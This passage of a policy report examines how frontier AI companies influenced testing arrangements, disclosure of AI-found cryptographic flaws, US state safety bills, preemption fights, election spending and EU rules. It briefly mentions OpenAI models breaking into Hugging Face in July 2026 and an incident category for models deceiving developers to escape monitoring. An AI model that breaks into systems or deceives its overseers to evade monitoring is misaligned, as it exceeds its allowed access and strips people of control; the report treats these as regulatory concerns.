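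Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that an AI bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the country's testing institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government repeatedly postponed the bill, partly to avoid a clash with the Trump administration, and the institute is still a directorate of Kyle's old department. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further and ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

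The memoranda can't fairly be blamed for the delay, since ministers had several other reasons for it. But each successful voluntary test makes the bill look less urgent, which suits companies that prefer to keep testing voluntary.

### Whom do the companies tell first?

Companies also decide who hears about discoveries they make in their own tests. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped each company separately find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they promptly told the American government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

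Others found out later and indirectly. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a public warning on 2 December without naming the algorithms. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The companies spoke publicly two days after the centre's confirmation.

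There is a good case for this order. Researchers who find a flaw in a product normally tell its maker first, but a weakness in the underlying mathematics affects everyone who uses the algorithm, and no single maker can fix it. Publishing the method would have helped attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography takes years. The American government also sets many of the standards that the rest of the world uses. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) treated the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent.

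Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it found one attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. It published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because they didn't affect any system in use. The company therefore seems to be following a sensible principle rather than automatically keeping such findings secret.

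The December case still gave a few organisations a large advantage. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could in theory have exploited a weakness before other countries fixed it, although nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic and OpenAI could also start planning their own move to safer cryptography before banks and hospitals knew they had to hurry. Both companies now want to finish that move in the first half of 2027. Two companies and one government made these decisions for everyone else, and no other government is publicly known to have had a say.

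### Knowledge for the state, or leverage for the company?

Officials can point to what they have learned from unreleased models, which neither institute would have seen without the companies' consent. The most useful tests need a version that customers can't buy. Government testers also know things that companies don't, including classified information about what attackers are trying to do. A minister deciding whether to warn the banks about a new model is better off with what the institutes learn, even if it comes with conditions.

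Critics can answer that a company has leverage over the government if it can withdraw access. The three developers that kept the British institute waiting in 2024 were not penalised. An institute with no models to test would lose much of its purpose, so its managers have a reason to avoid offending the companies. The Cabinet Office's mild response to losing access to Mythos 5.1 fits this account, though officials may have responded mildly because they knew the US government was behind it.

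No public document shows a company threatening to end testing unless it got a softer rule. The clearest interruption to testing so far came at the White House's request. This suggests that the critics have identified a real weakness, but that the US government can exploit it as well as the companies. For Britain, the US government may now be a bigger risk than the companies.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, doesn't need a company's consent.

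| | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Company's consent | Company's consent, under signed agreements | AI Act |
| Testing before release | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes, if the company agrees | No routine right. The power is aimed at models on the market |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | No penalty in the agreements' public terms | Fine |
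| After a bad result | Advice to the company and ministers | Advice to the company and other agencies | Possible order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |

The AI Office can ask for a model's source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Office has to give reasons and state what it wants to find out, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Disliking the result doesn't entitle a company to end the arrangement.

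On the other hand, the EU's power to compel access has hardly been used, while the British and American testers have years of practice. Companies may also reveal less under compulsion than when they cooperate. A company under investigation will probably let its lawyers answer and hand over only what the request specifies, whereas engineers who want help finding a flaw will volunteer details that officials would not have known to ask for.

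The two methods would work better together. A British government with a power like the EU's could keep testing by agreement and use the power only if a company stopped cooperating, and the company would have less to gain from stopping. Kyle proposed roughly this in 2024. But such a power wouldn't have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to British customers and a British law can't make the US government let it leave the country.

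## State and federal law in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so companies in the United States have dealt with states one at a time. California, New York and Illinois have all considered such bills since 2024, and the bills are similar enough that comparing a company's responses to them can show whether it is consistent. A company that objects to one bill on principle should object to the next on the same principle, even if the next costs less to comply with.

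### Four bills on the same subject

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down and submit to outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could also have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

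Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, requires much less. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also explain in the framework how they set their risk thresholds, but the state doesn't judge whether those thresholds are strict enough.

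New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and has the same revenue threshold but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The table shows the positions that companies took in letters and public statements, or through their trade associations.

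| Bill | Core duty | In favour | Against | Changes sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety protocol, audits, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk, liability for harm | Anthropic, hesitantly and after amendments; Elon Musk, head of xAI, cautiously | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic: no new agency, and few penalties before harm occurs. OpenAI: leave the matter to federal law | Vetoed in September 2024 |
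| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Anthropic | Meta; OpenAI, without naming the bill; Google, through trade associations | OpenAI: count certain other commitments as compliance | In force since January 2026, after many cuts |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic, at signing | – | – | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
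| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | – | – | – | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### The objections to SB 1047

Meta complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also argued that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. A joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

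OpenAI (2024) objected instead that frontier models raise national security questions, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and that only the federal government has the expertise to deal with them. It said states should keep to narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

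Wiener's reply is a bit unfair, since someone who thinks the wrong government is acting doesn't need to argue about the details. But in its letter, OpenAI also named three federal bills it supported. One backed the government's testing institute, another gave researchers access to computing, and the third paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed a safety duty on the company. If OpenAI wanted federal rules in place of California's, it could have proposed some.

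Anthropic gave the most detailed response to the bill. In July 2024 it told legislators that it would support the bill only if they made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was, and that applying its own framework to a single product launch had turned up many ambiguities. It wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols, and to share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

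Legislators adopted many of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain of this and still worried about the audits.

### Why disclosure was easier to accept than liability

Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down several ports and cause $1.2 billion of damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued the company, and a court would have weighed the quality of its safety protocol in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The company could have owed a large part of the $1.2 billion. Under SB 53, the company has to report the attack, and the state can fine it up to $1 million if it broke its own framework. Victims may sue under ordinary law in either case, but SB 53 doesn't help them win.

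A company can budget for disclosure because it knows roughly what a report costs to write. It can't budget for a lawsuit that may never happen or may ruin it. A duty not to release a dangerous model is also hard to budget for, because a dispute over one test could delay a product for months while competitors sell theirs.

The companies' best argument is that judges and officials would have had to apply a standard that engineers hadn't yet worked out. This is a strong objection to detailed rules written in advance, but a weaker one to liability, because courts regularly decide whether a company was careless without official standards for its industry. Anthropic made a similar point in July 2024, writing that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to try. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a campaign group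 that sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and thought the other companies were simply afraid of being treated like every other industry.

### What Newsom's veto shows

Newsom (2024) opposed the bill for different reasons than OpenAI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whatever people used it for.

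A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and places its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. His two decisions aren't flatly contradictory, because a size threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure than in one that can block a release. But it is hard to believe that the threshold was his main objection in 2024, since the big difference between the bills is how much they demand of companies.

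Newsom vetoed the bill after most of the large developers, several trade associations and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had sent letters about it. His preference for looking at how people use a model resembles NetChoice's argument, but many academics shared that preference, so the veto message is poor evidence that any one company persuaded him.

The evidence on SB 53 is much better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also let companies withhold their risk assessments of internally used models from the public,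 though the state still gets confidential summaries.

The committee's explanation is more direct than most in the EU's record, but it doesn't say which opponent obtained which cut. The opponents the committee names are mostly trade associations, through which a company can oppose a law without signing the letter itself. Two such groups with Google and Meta among their members opposed SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

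Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have left the state with little to enforce against OpenAI. The letter never mentions SB 53, so Government Technology overstates what OpenAI put in writing when it counts the company, along with Meta, among the bill's most vocal opponents.

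In one cut that has already mattered, legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident so that some categories count only if they cause actual harm. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California.

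In September 2026 Newsom responded to that summer's incidents by ordering new safety rules, which revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

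He also signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance opposed both as premature, while OpenAI supported them and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI still holds that Congress should set the rules for frontier models, but its view of what states may do in the meantime has changed a great deal since 2024.

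### Supporting a law that requires what you already do

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It acknowledged that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, but argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. Wiener's office made the same case, describing SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

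A cynic would say that Anthropic gave up nothing and got the state to impose its own practices on its rivals. The bill's history partly supports this. In July 2024 Anthropic had asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, no new agency, no whistleblower rules for contractors, and the right to publish a redacted framework while keeping the full version for five years. SB 53 has all of these, but it lacks the liability provision that Anthropic had described as the core of its proposal.

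Anthropic had explained in August 2024 that the provision mattered because, under a law that required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes slightly further by letting the state fine a company that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't penalise a company for having a weak one. Anthropic's endorsement doesn't mention liability, even in its list of ways to strengthen the law later, which are more detail about tests, a better way of deciding which models to cover, and powers for regulators to update the rules. Anthropic may have preferred a weaker law to another veto. That would be a reasonable judgement, but the company could have explained it in the endorsement.

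SB 53 exempts small firms from most of its duties, which weakens the cynical account, because companies that use regulation against competitors usually want rules that small firms can't afford. The rivals the bill binds are companies of Anthropic's size, some of which had been careless. xAI, for example, had released Grok 4 without a model card two months before the endorsement. If a practice is good for the public, it matters little to the public whether the company promoting it also benefits.

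A law like this also constrains the companies that support it, though only slightly, because they can no longer quietly stop doing what it requires. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise not to build models it couldn't make safe, and SB 53 required it only to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face it, and a far smaller share for the largest, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

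Anthropic's support for SB 53 is real support for regulation, but it is weak evidence of how much regulation Anthropic would accept. Its hesitant backing for SB 1047 is better evidence, because that bill could have burdened the company heavily. OpenAI's support for the auditing laws should also be judged by how much those laws would burden it, since it agreed with the White House in the same year to hire a safety auditor.

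SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. One of its three leads, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind at the time, and the report recommended more outside checking than SB 53 contains.

### One national rule or many state rules?

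Nearly all the frontier companies, including Anthropic, would prefer a federal law, but they disagree about what should happen until one passes. Preemption would settle that question by overriding the states' laws, whether or not a federal rule replaced them.

OpenAI (2025) argued that a "patchwork" resulting from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. That number is less alarming than it sounds, because most bills never become law. The state laws on frontier safety are also close copies of one another. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets New York's reporting deadline and, except in emergencies, California's. OpenAI's argument is stronger for AI law as a whole, because states have passed quite different rules on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes.

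A better argument for preemption is that the strictest large state tends to set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there, because a developer can't easily make a separate model for each state. OpenAI's point about expertise is also sound for testing, since federal agencies, unlike California, have classified information about weapons. It is less relevant to whether a company should publish its safety framework or protect whistleblowers.

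One argument for state laws is that Congress hasn't acted. Another, made by Bommasani and colleagues, is that states can experiment and learn from one another, provided they keep their rules compatible. Illinois now requires the audits that California dropped, so other states will be able to see whether audits find anything. California's law also makes some room for a federal standard. The state's emergency office can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a company that follows them also meets its state reporting duty. OpenAI praised the law for creating a path to "harmonization" with the federal government.

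Legislators in the three states also work together. According to Wiener's office, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the frontier companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. They presented the agreement as an addition to state and federal law.

### What the companies told the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent submissions that March. OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI bills in exchange for cooperating voluntarily with federal agencies. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic didn't ask for preemption in its submission, which concentrated on tighter export controls, more electricity for data centres and testing models for national security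 risks.

OpenAI and Google both appealed to competition with China. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Abiri, a law professor, thinks this argument fails even if the goal is to stay ahead, because any lead a country gained by dropping its safety rules would soon disappear. The measured gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two per cent in 13 months.

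His figures show that leads are short, but not that rules are harmless. Someone who fears China could just as well conclude that a country with a two per cent lead can't risk any delay. The companies' side has not estimated how long the delay would be. Publishing a framework that already exists would hardly slow a company down, and no existing state law can stop a release the way SB 1047 could have.

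OpenAI's proposal is the most revealing of the three because it departs from the company's earlier positions. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Seven months later, it asked the federal government to remove the state rules and rely on voluntary cooperation. By September 2026, it wanted mandatory federal rules. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the summer's incidents, or it may have expected Congress to act soon and wanted to help shape the result.

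### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked the states without creating a national standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill failed that autumn.

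President Trump then issued his executive order of December 2025. Besides setting up the task force to sue states, it directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A state can defend a law in court, but the threat of losing money may discourage its legislators from passing one.

As of December 2026, the states' laws on frontier AI still stand, and New York has opened registration for developers. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Democratic control of Congress from January makes strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The companies that asked for one national rule may therefore get a stricter one than they had in mind in March 2025, and they could ask for preemption of state laws in return.

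### Spending on elections

Lobbyists try to persuade whoever holds office, while election spending can also change who holds it. The spending can influence even politicians who never meet a lobbyist, because they know a hostile campaign would hurt their chances of winning. Much of the money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

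The largest industry-backed group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. It favours a single national framework and opposes candidates who support strict state laws. Its first target was Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could see that sponsoring a similar bill might lead the group to oppose them too. Meta set up separate groups for state races.

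On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. This was a fifth or less of what Leading the Future's backers had promised, though Public First Action had other donors. Anthropic disclosed its gift voluntarily. Nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors, whereas super PACs must report theirs to the Federal Election Commission.

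Even people who welcome Anthropic's aims should be uneasy that, like Meta, it is helping to choose the people who write the next AI law, which it will have to obey. Anthropic could answer that if it stayed out, the only large sums would come from opponents of regulation. That is true, but every participant in an arms race can make the same argument.

According to Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in November 2026 and the safety-minded ones did well, but AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results therefore don't show that voters chose between the two sides. When AI did come up, candidates of both parties talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). SB 53 deals with none of these. When one party wins by wide margins, a group's success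 also depends heavily on how many of that party's candidates it supported.

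## Moving between jurisdictions: exit threats, trade pressure and common standards

A frontier AI company sells much the same model worldwide, so it can use its position in one country to affect the rules in another. It can threaten to leave a market, or delay its releases there. It can ask its home government to pressure a foreign one, or ask a regulator to accept compliance with another government's rules. Rules also spread without any such effort, because companies apply them everywhere or other legislatures copy them.

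### Threats to leave and late releases

On 24 May 2023, during a tour of Europe, Sam Altman told journalists that the current draft of the AI Act "would be overregulating", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). He said OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

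The Decoder (2023) argued that Altman had only stated the obvious, since a company that can't obey a law has to stop doing business under it. But some lawmakers took his remark as a threat, and Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, said they wouldn't be "blackmailed". Any such threat wasn't very credible, because OpenAI would have been leaving a market of more than 500 million people to Google. Daily Sabah (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, another member of the European Parliament, expected some amendments but doubted that they would change the law's overall direction. Parliament still voted for new duties on foundation models three weeks later.

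Companies have also held products back from Europe. This puts more pressure on a government than a remark to journalists, because voters can see what they are missing. Google left out the EU when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy, and Google launched Bard in the EU that July. OpenAI released its Sora video generator in most countries in December 2024 but didn't bring it to the EU and Britain until late February 2025. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too "unpredictable". Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU.

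These cases are poor evidence that the AI Act drives products away. Google's and Meta's disputes with regulators were mainly about privacy law, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that holds back a product is being careful or applying pressure. If the company gives a specific reason, they can check whether it releases the product once the problem is solved, as Google did with Bard. Meta's complaint about unpredictable regulation was much vaguer. The underlying dispute was about training on Europeans' posts, but a regulator can't easily satisfy a general demand for predictability.

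### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reports that American officials called the Code excessively burdensome, also sent the letter to several European governments, and offered the help of their own technical experts.

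Accounts of what the officials wanted differ. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, or at least to make the Code more flexible, less prescriptive, closer to the Act and more protective of trade secrets. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reported that they wanted the Code withdrawn. Bertuzzi's account is probably more reliable, since his publication had seen the detailed comments. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reported that a leading AI scientist thought the drafters should treat the comments as helpful suggestions.

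The Code then missed its deadline of 2 May. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American companies and the Trump administration. An AI Office official cited in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) attributed it to requests for the Commission to keep the consultations open longer. Both explanations may be true, because people who dislike a draft often ask for more time to discuss it.

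The administration has also made trade threats. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose "substantial tariffs" and restrict chip exports to countries that held back American digital companies. That December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) promised similar retaliation against "other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy", Fortune (2025) reported. It also warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services, and named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Mistral was on the list, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral had lobbied for lighter EU rules on AI, but could therefore suffer because the administration found other EU digital rules too strict.

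The Korea Times (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative was investigating the EU, South Korea and Australia, and that its head, Jamieson Greer, hoped for "outcomes" that would protect American companies from foreign digital rules. The investigations use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs on countries with unfair trade practices. In July Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices over what he considered unfair fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He named Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, and wrote that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

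The AI Act doesn't seem to have been the main target. A few days earlier, members of Congress had asked for a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which deal with competition and online platforms, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the threats could still make the Commission more cautious about fining an American company under the AI Act, since a fine might lead to tariffs on European cars or wine.

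The administration has also resisted global rules, though not absolutely. "We totally reject global governance of AI," White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings notes that Kratsios also called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity", and that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

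### Did the companies ask for this?

Meta more or less announced that it would take its complaints about the EU's draft Code to the US administration. In February 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and noted that the new US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies. "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience," he added, as Volpicelli and colleagues reported. The US Mission's letter followed about two months later.

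The administration's requests also resemble the companies' complaints. Google criticised the Code for exposing trade secrets, and Meta criticised it for going beyond the Act (Gross, 2025, *EU's new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard*). Both criticisms came after the American letter, so they show that the companies and the administration agreed, but not who persuaded whom.

Companies can make such complaints officially through the USTR, which invites comments before publishing its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The Consumer Technology Association's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) describes the report as a way for industry to communicate its concerns to the government. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked the USTR to treat the AI Act as a barrier, along with EU laws on privacy and competition. It claimed that each of these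 laws costs, or is likely to cost, large American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) adds that such costs could deter investment and help China catch up. Trade associations such as NetChoice, which had fought California's SB 1047, repeated the administration's warnings that the EU was giving other countries a blueprint for targeting American firms.

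The consumer group Public Citizen overgeneralises when it concludes from the pattern of American trade policy that the Trump administration is "Doing Big Tech's Bidding", the title of a map on its *National Trade Estimate Report* page. Trump has his own reasons to attack EU fines, which he has called a form of taxation, and in 2026 his administration restricted the release of new models by Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet also saw no change in how American companies engaged with the Code after Trump took office. The official called them "very proactive" and said they weren't pulling back.

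The evidence is strongest for Meta, which said publicly that it would tell the administration about its problems. It is weaker for Google and weaker still for OpenAI and Anthropic, which soon agreed to sign the Code. No published document shows that a company asked for the letter or supplied its text.

### Using the EU's Code in California

In August 2025 OpenAI used European rules to argue for lighter American ones. Lehane wrote in his letter to Governor Newsom that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", so the state should accept it as a way to comply with its own rules. He also repeated OpenAI's argument that states lack the federal government's expertise.

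If a company has already tested a model for the EU, California gains little by making it repeat the test in a different format. But the proposal in the letter would have done much more than spare companies duplicate work. A developer would have counted as compliant once it signed the Code, with no requirement to follow it. An agreement with a federal agency would also have been enough, so a company could have skipped the Code and offered its models for voluntary testing instead.

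Californians would also have lost the public record that SB 53 was meant to create, because a company could have met every EU requirement without publishing its safety framework.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, calls the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks the regime that suits it best. The term fairly describes the letter's wording, but not every form of recognition. For instance, California could accept a copy of an incident report written for the EU if it contained the same facts and arrived as early as a California report would.

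California didn't adopt OpenAI's proposal. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how its framework uses national and international standards. The framework can therefore include measures from the Code, but the developer still has to publish and follow it. The law lets developers comply with other rules instead only for incident reporting, and only if those are federal rules that the state has designated. A year after the letter, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

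### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies follow an EU rule worldwide because that is easier than having two versions of a product, and de jure when other countries copy the rule into their own law.

Some of the EU's AI rules are more likely than others to spread to other countries through company practice. A developer trains a large model once, so if the AI Act leads it to remove pirated books from the training data or test for a dangerous ability, customers in Brazil benefit too. But a report to the AI Office doesn't help anyone in Brazil unless the company publishes it. Companies can also switch product features on and off by country, as the late releases in Europe show.

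Some evidence suggests that the Act affects companies it doesn't bind. Nearly half of the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures are not legally required to follow it, according to research covered in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). This shows that the Act is well known, but citing a law takes almost no effort, and a company may do so only to reassure a European customer.

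The Code could have a stronger effect because most large developers signed it. Vivien Peaden, a technology lawyer, told Gross that if four of the five main providers follow the Code, the others will too. Jeff Le, a policy consultant, thought the large companies were probably settling on a framework they could work with and perhaps influence. Chatham House expects the Code to have global impact, but acknowledges that people disagree about how far other countries will copy EU rules on AI.

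Other claims of a Brussels effect are weaker. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) saw signs of a continuing effect in the Commission's refusal that July to pause the Act. The refusal showed only that the EU was keeping to its own timetable, and four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Companies now write similar safety frameworks for Europe and America, but this is also weak evidence because the companies started the practice themselves.

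### Rules in Asia and the G7

The de jure effect is easier to check, by comparing other countries' rules with the EU's.

| Place | Main rules | Legal force | Similarity to the EU's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion act, passed in May 2025 | Law without penalties | Low. It mainly supports research and use, and asks companies to cooperate |
| South Korea | AI framework act, in force since January 2026 | Law with fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Fairly high. It has duties for high-impact uses, generated content and very large models |
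| G7 countries | Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) and reporting scheme (2025) | Voluntary | Similar topics, but no supervisor |
| China | Rules on public generative AI (2023) and company safety commitments (2024) | The rules are binding, the commitments voluntary | Low for the rules. The commitments resemble those made at Seoul |
| Singapore | Governance framework for generative AI (2024) | Voluntary | Low |

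South Korea is the best example of a country copying EU law, since it also makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. But its threshold for very large models is 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Its maximum fine is trivial for a frontier company, and the government decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea may have borrowed the EU's categories but wanted a milder law. If the US carries out its threat to punish an "EU-style strategy", other countries will have another reason to make their versions milder too.

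Companies can offer investment as well as threaten to leave, and a government that wants more offices and data centres may hesitate to pass a strict law. Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in April 2023 and talked about opening an office in Tokyo, which OpenAI did a year later. But Japan had preferred voluntary guidelines for AI well before ChatGPT, so OpenAI had little to do with the country's light approach.

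In Singapore, companies came closer to co-drafting. Google and Microsoft were among the leading founding members of the AI Verify Foundation, which developed the 2024 framework with a government agency. Singapore has also mapped its testing tools to the US government's AI risk management framework, so it doesn't use only the EU as a model.

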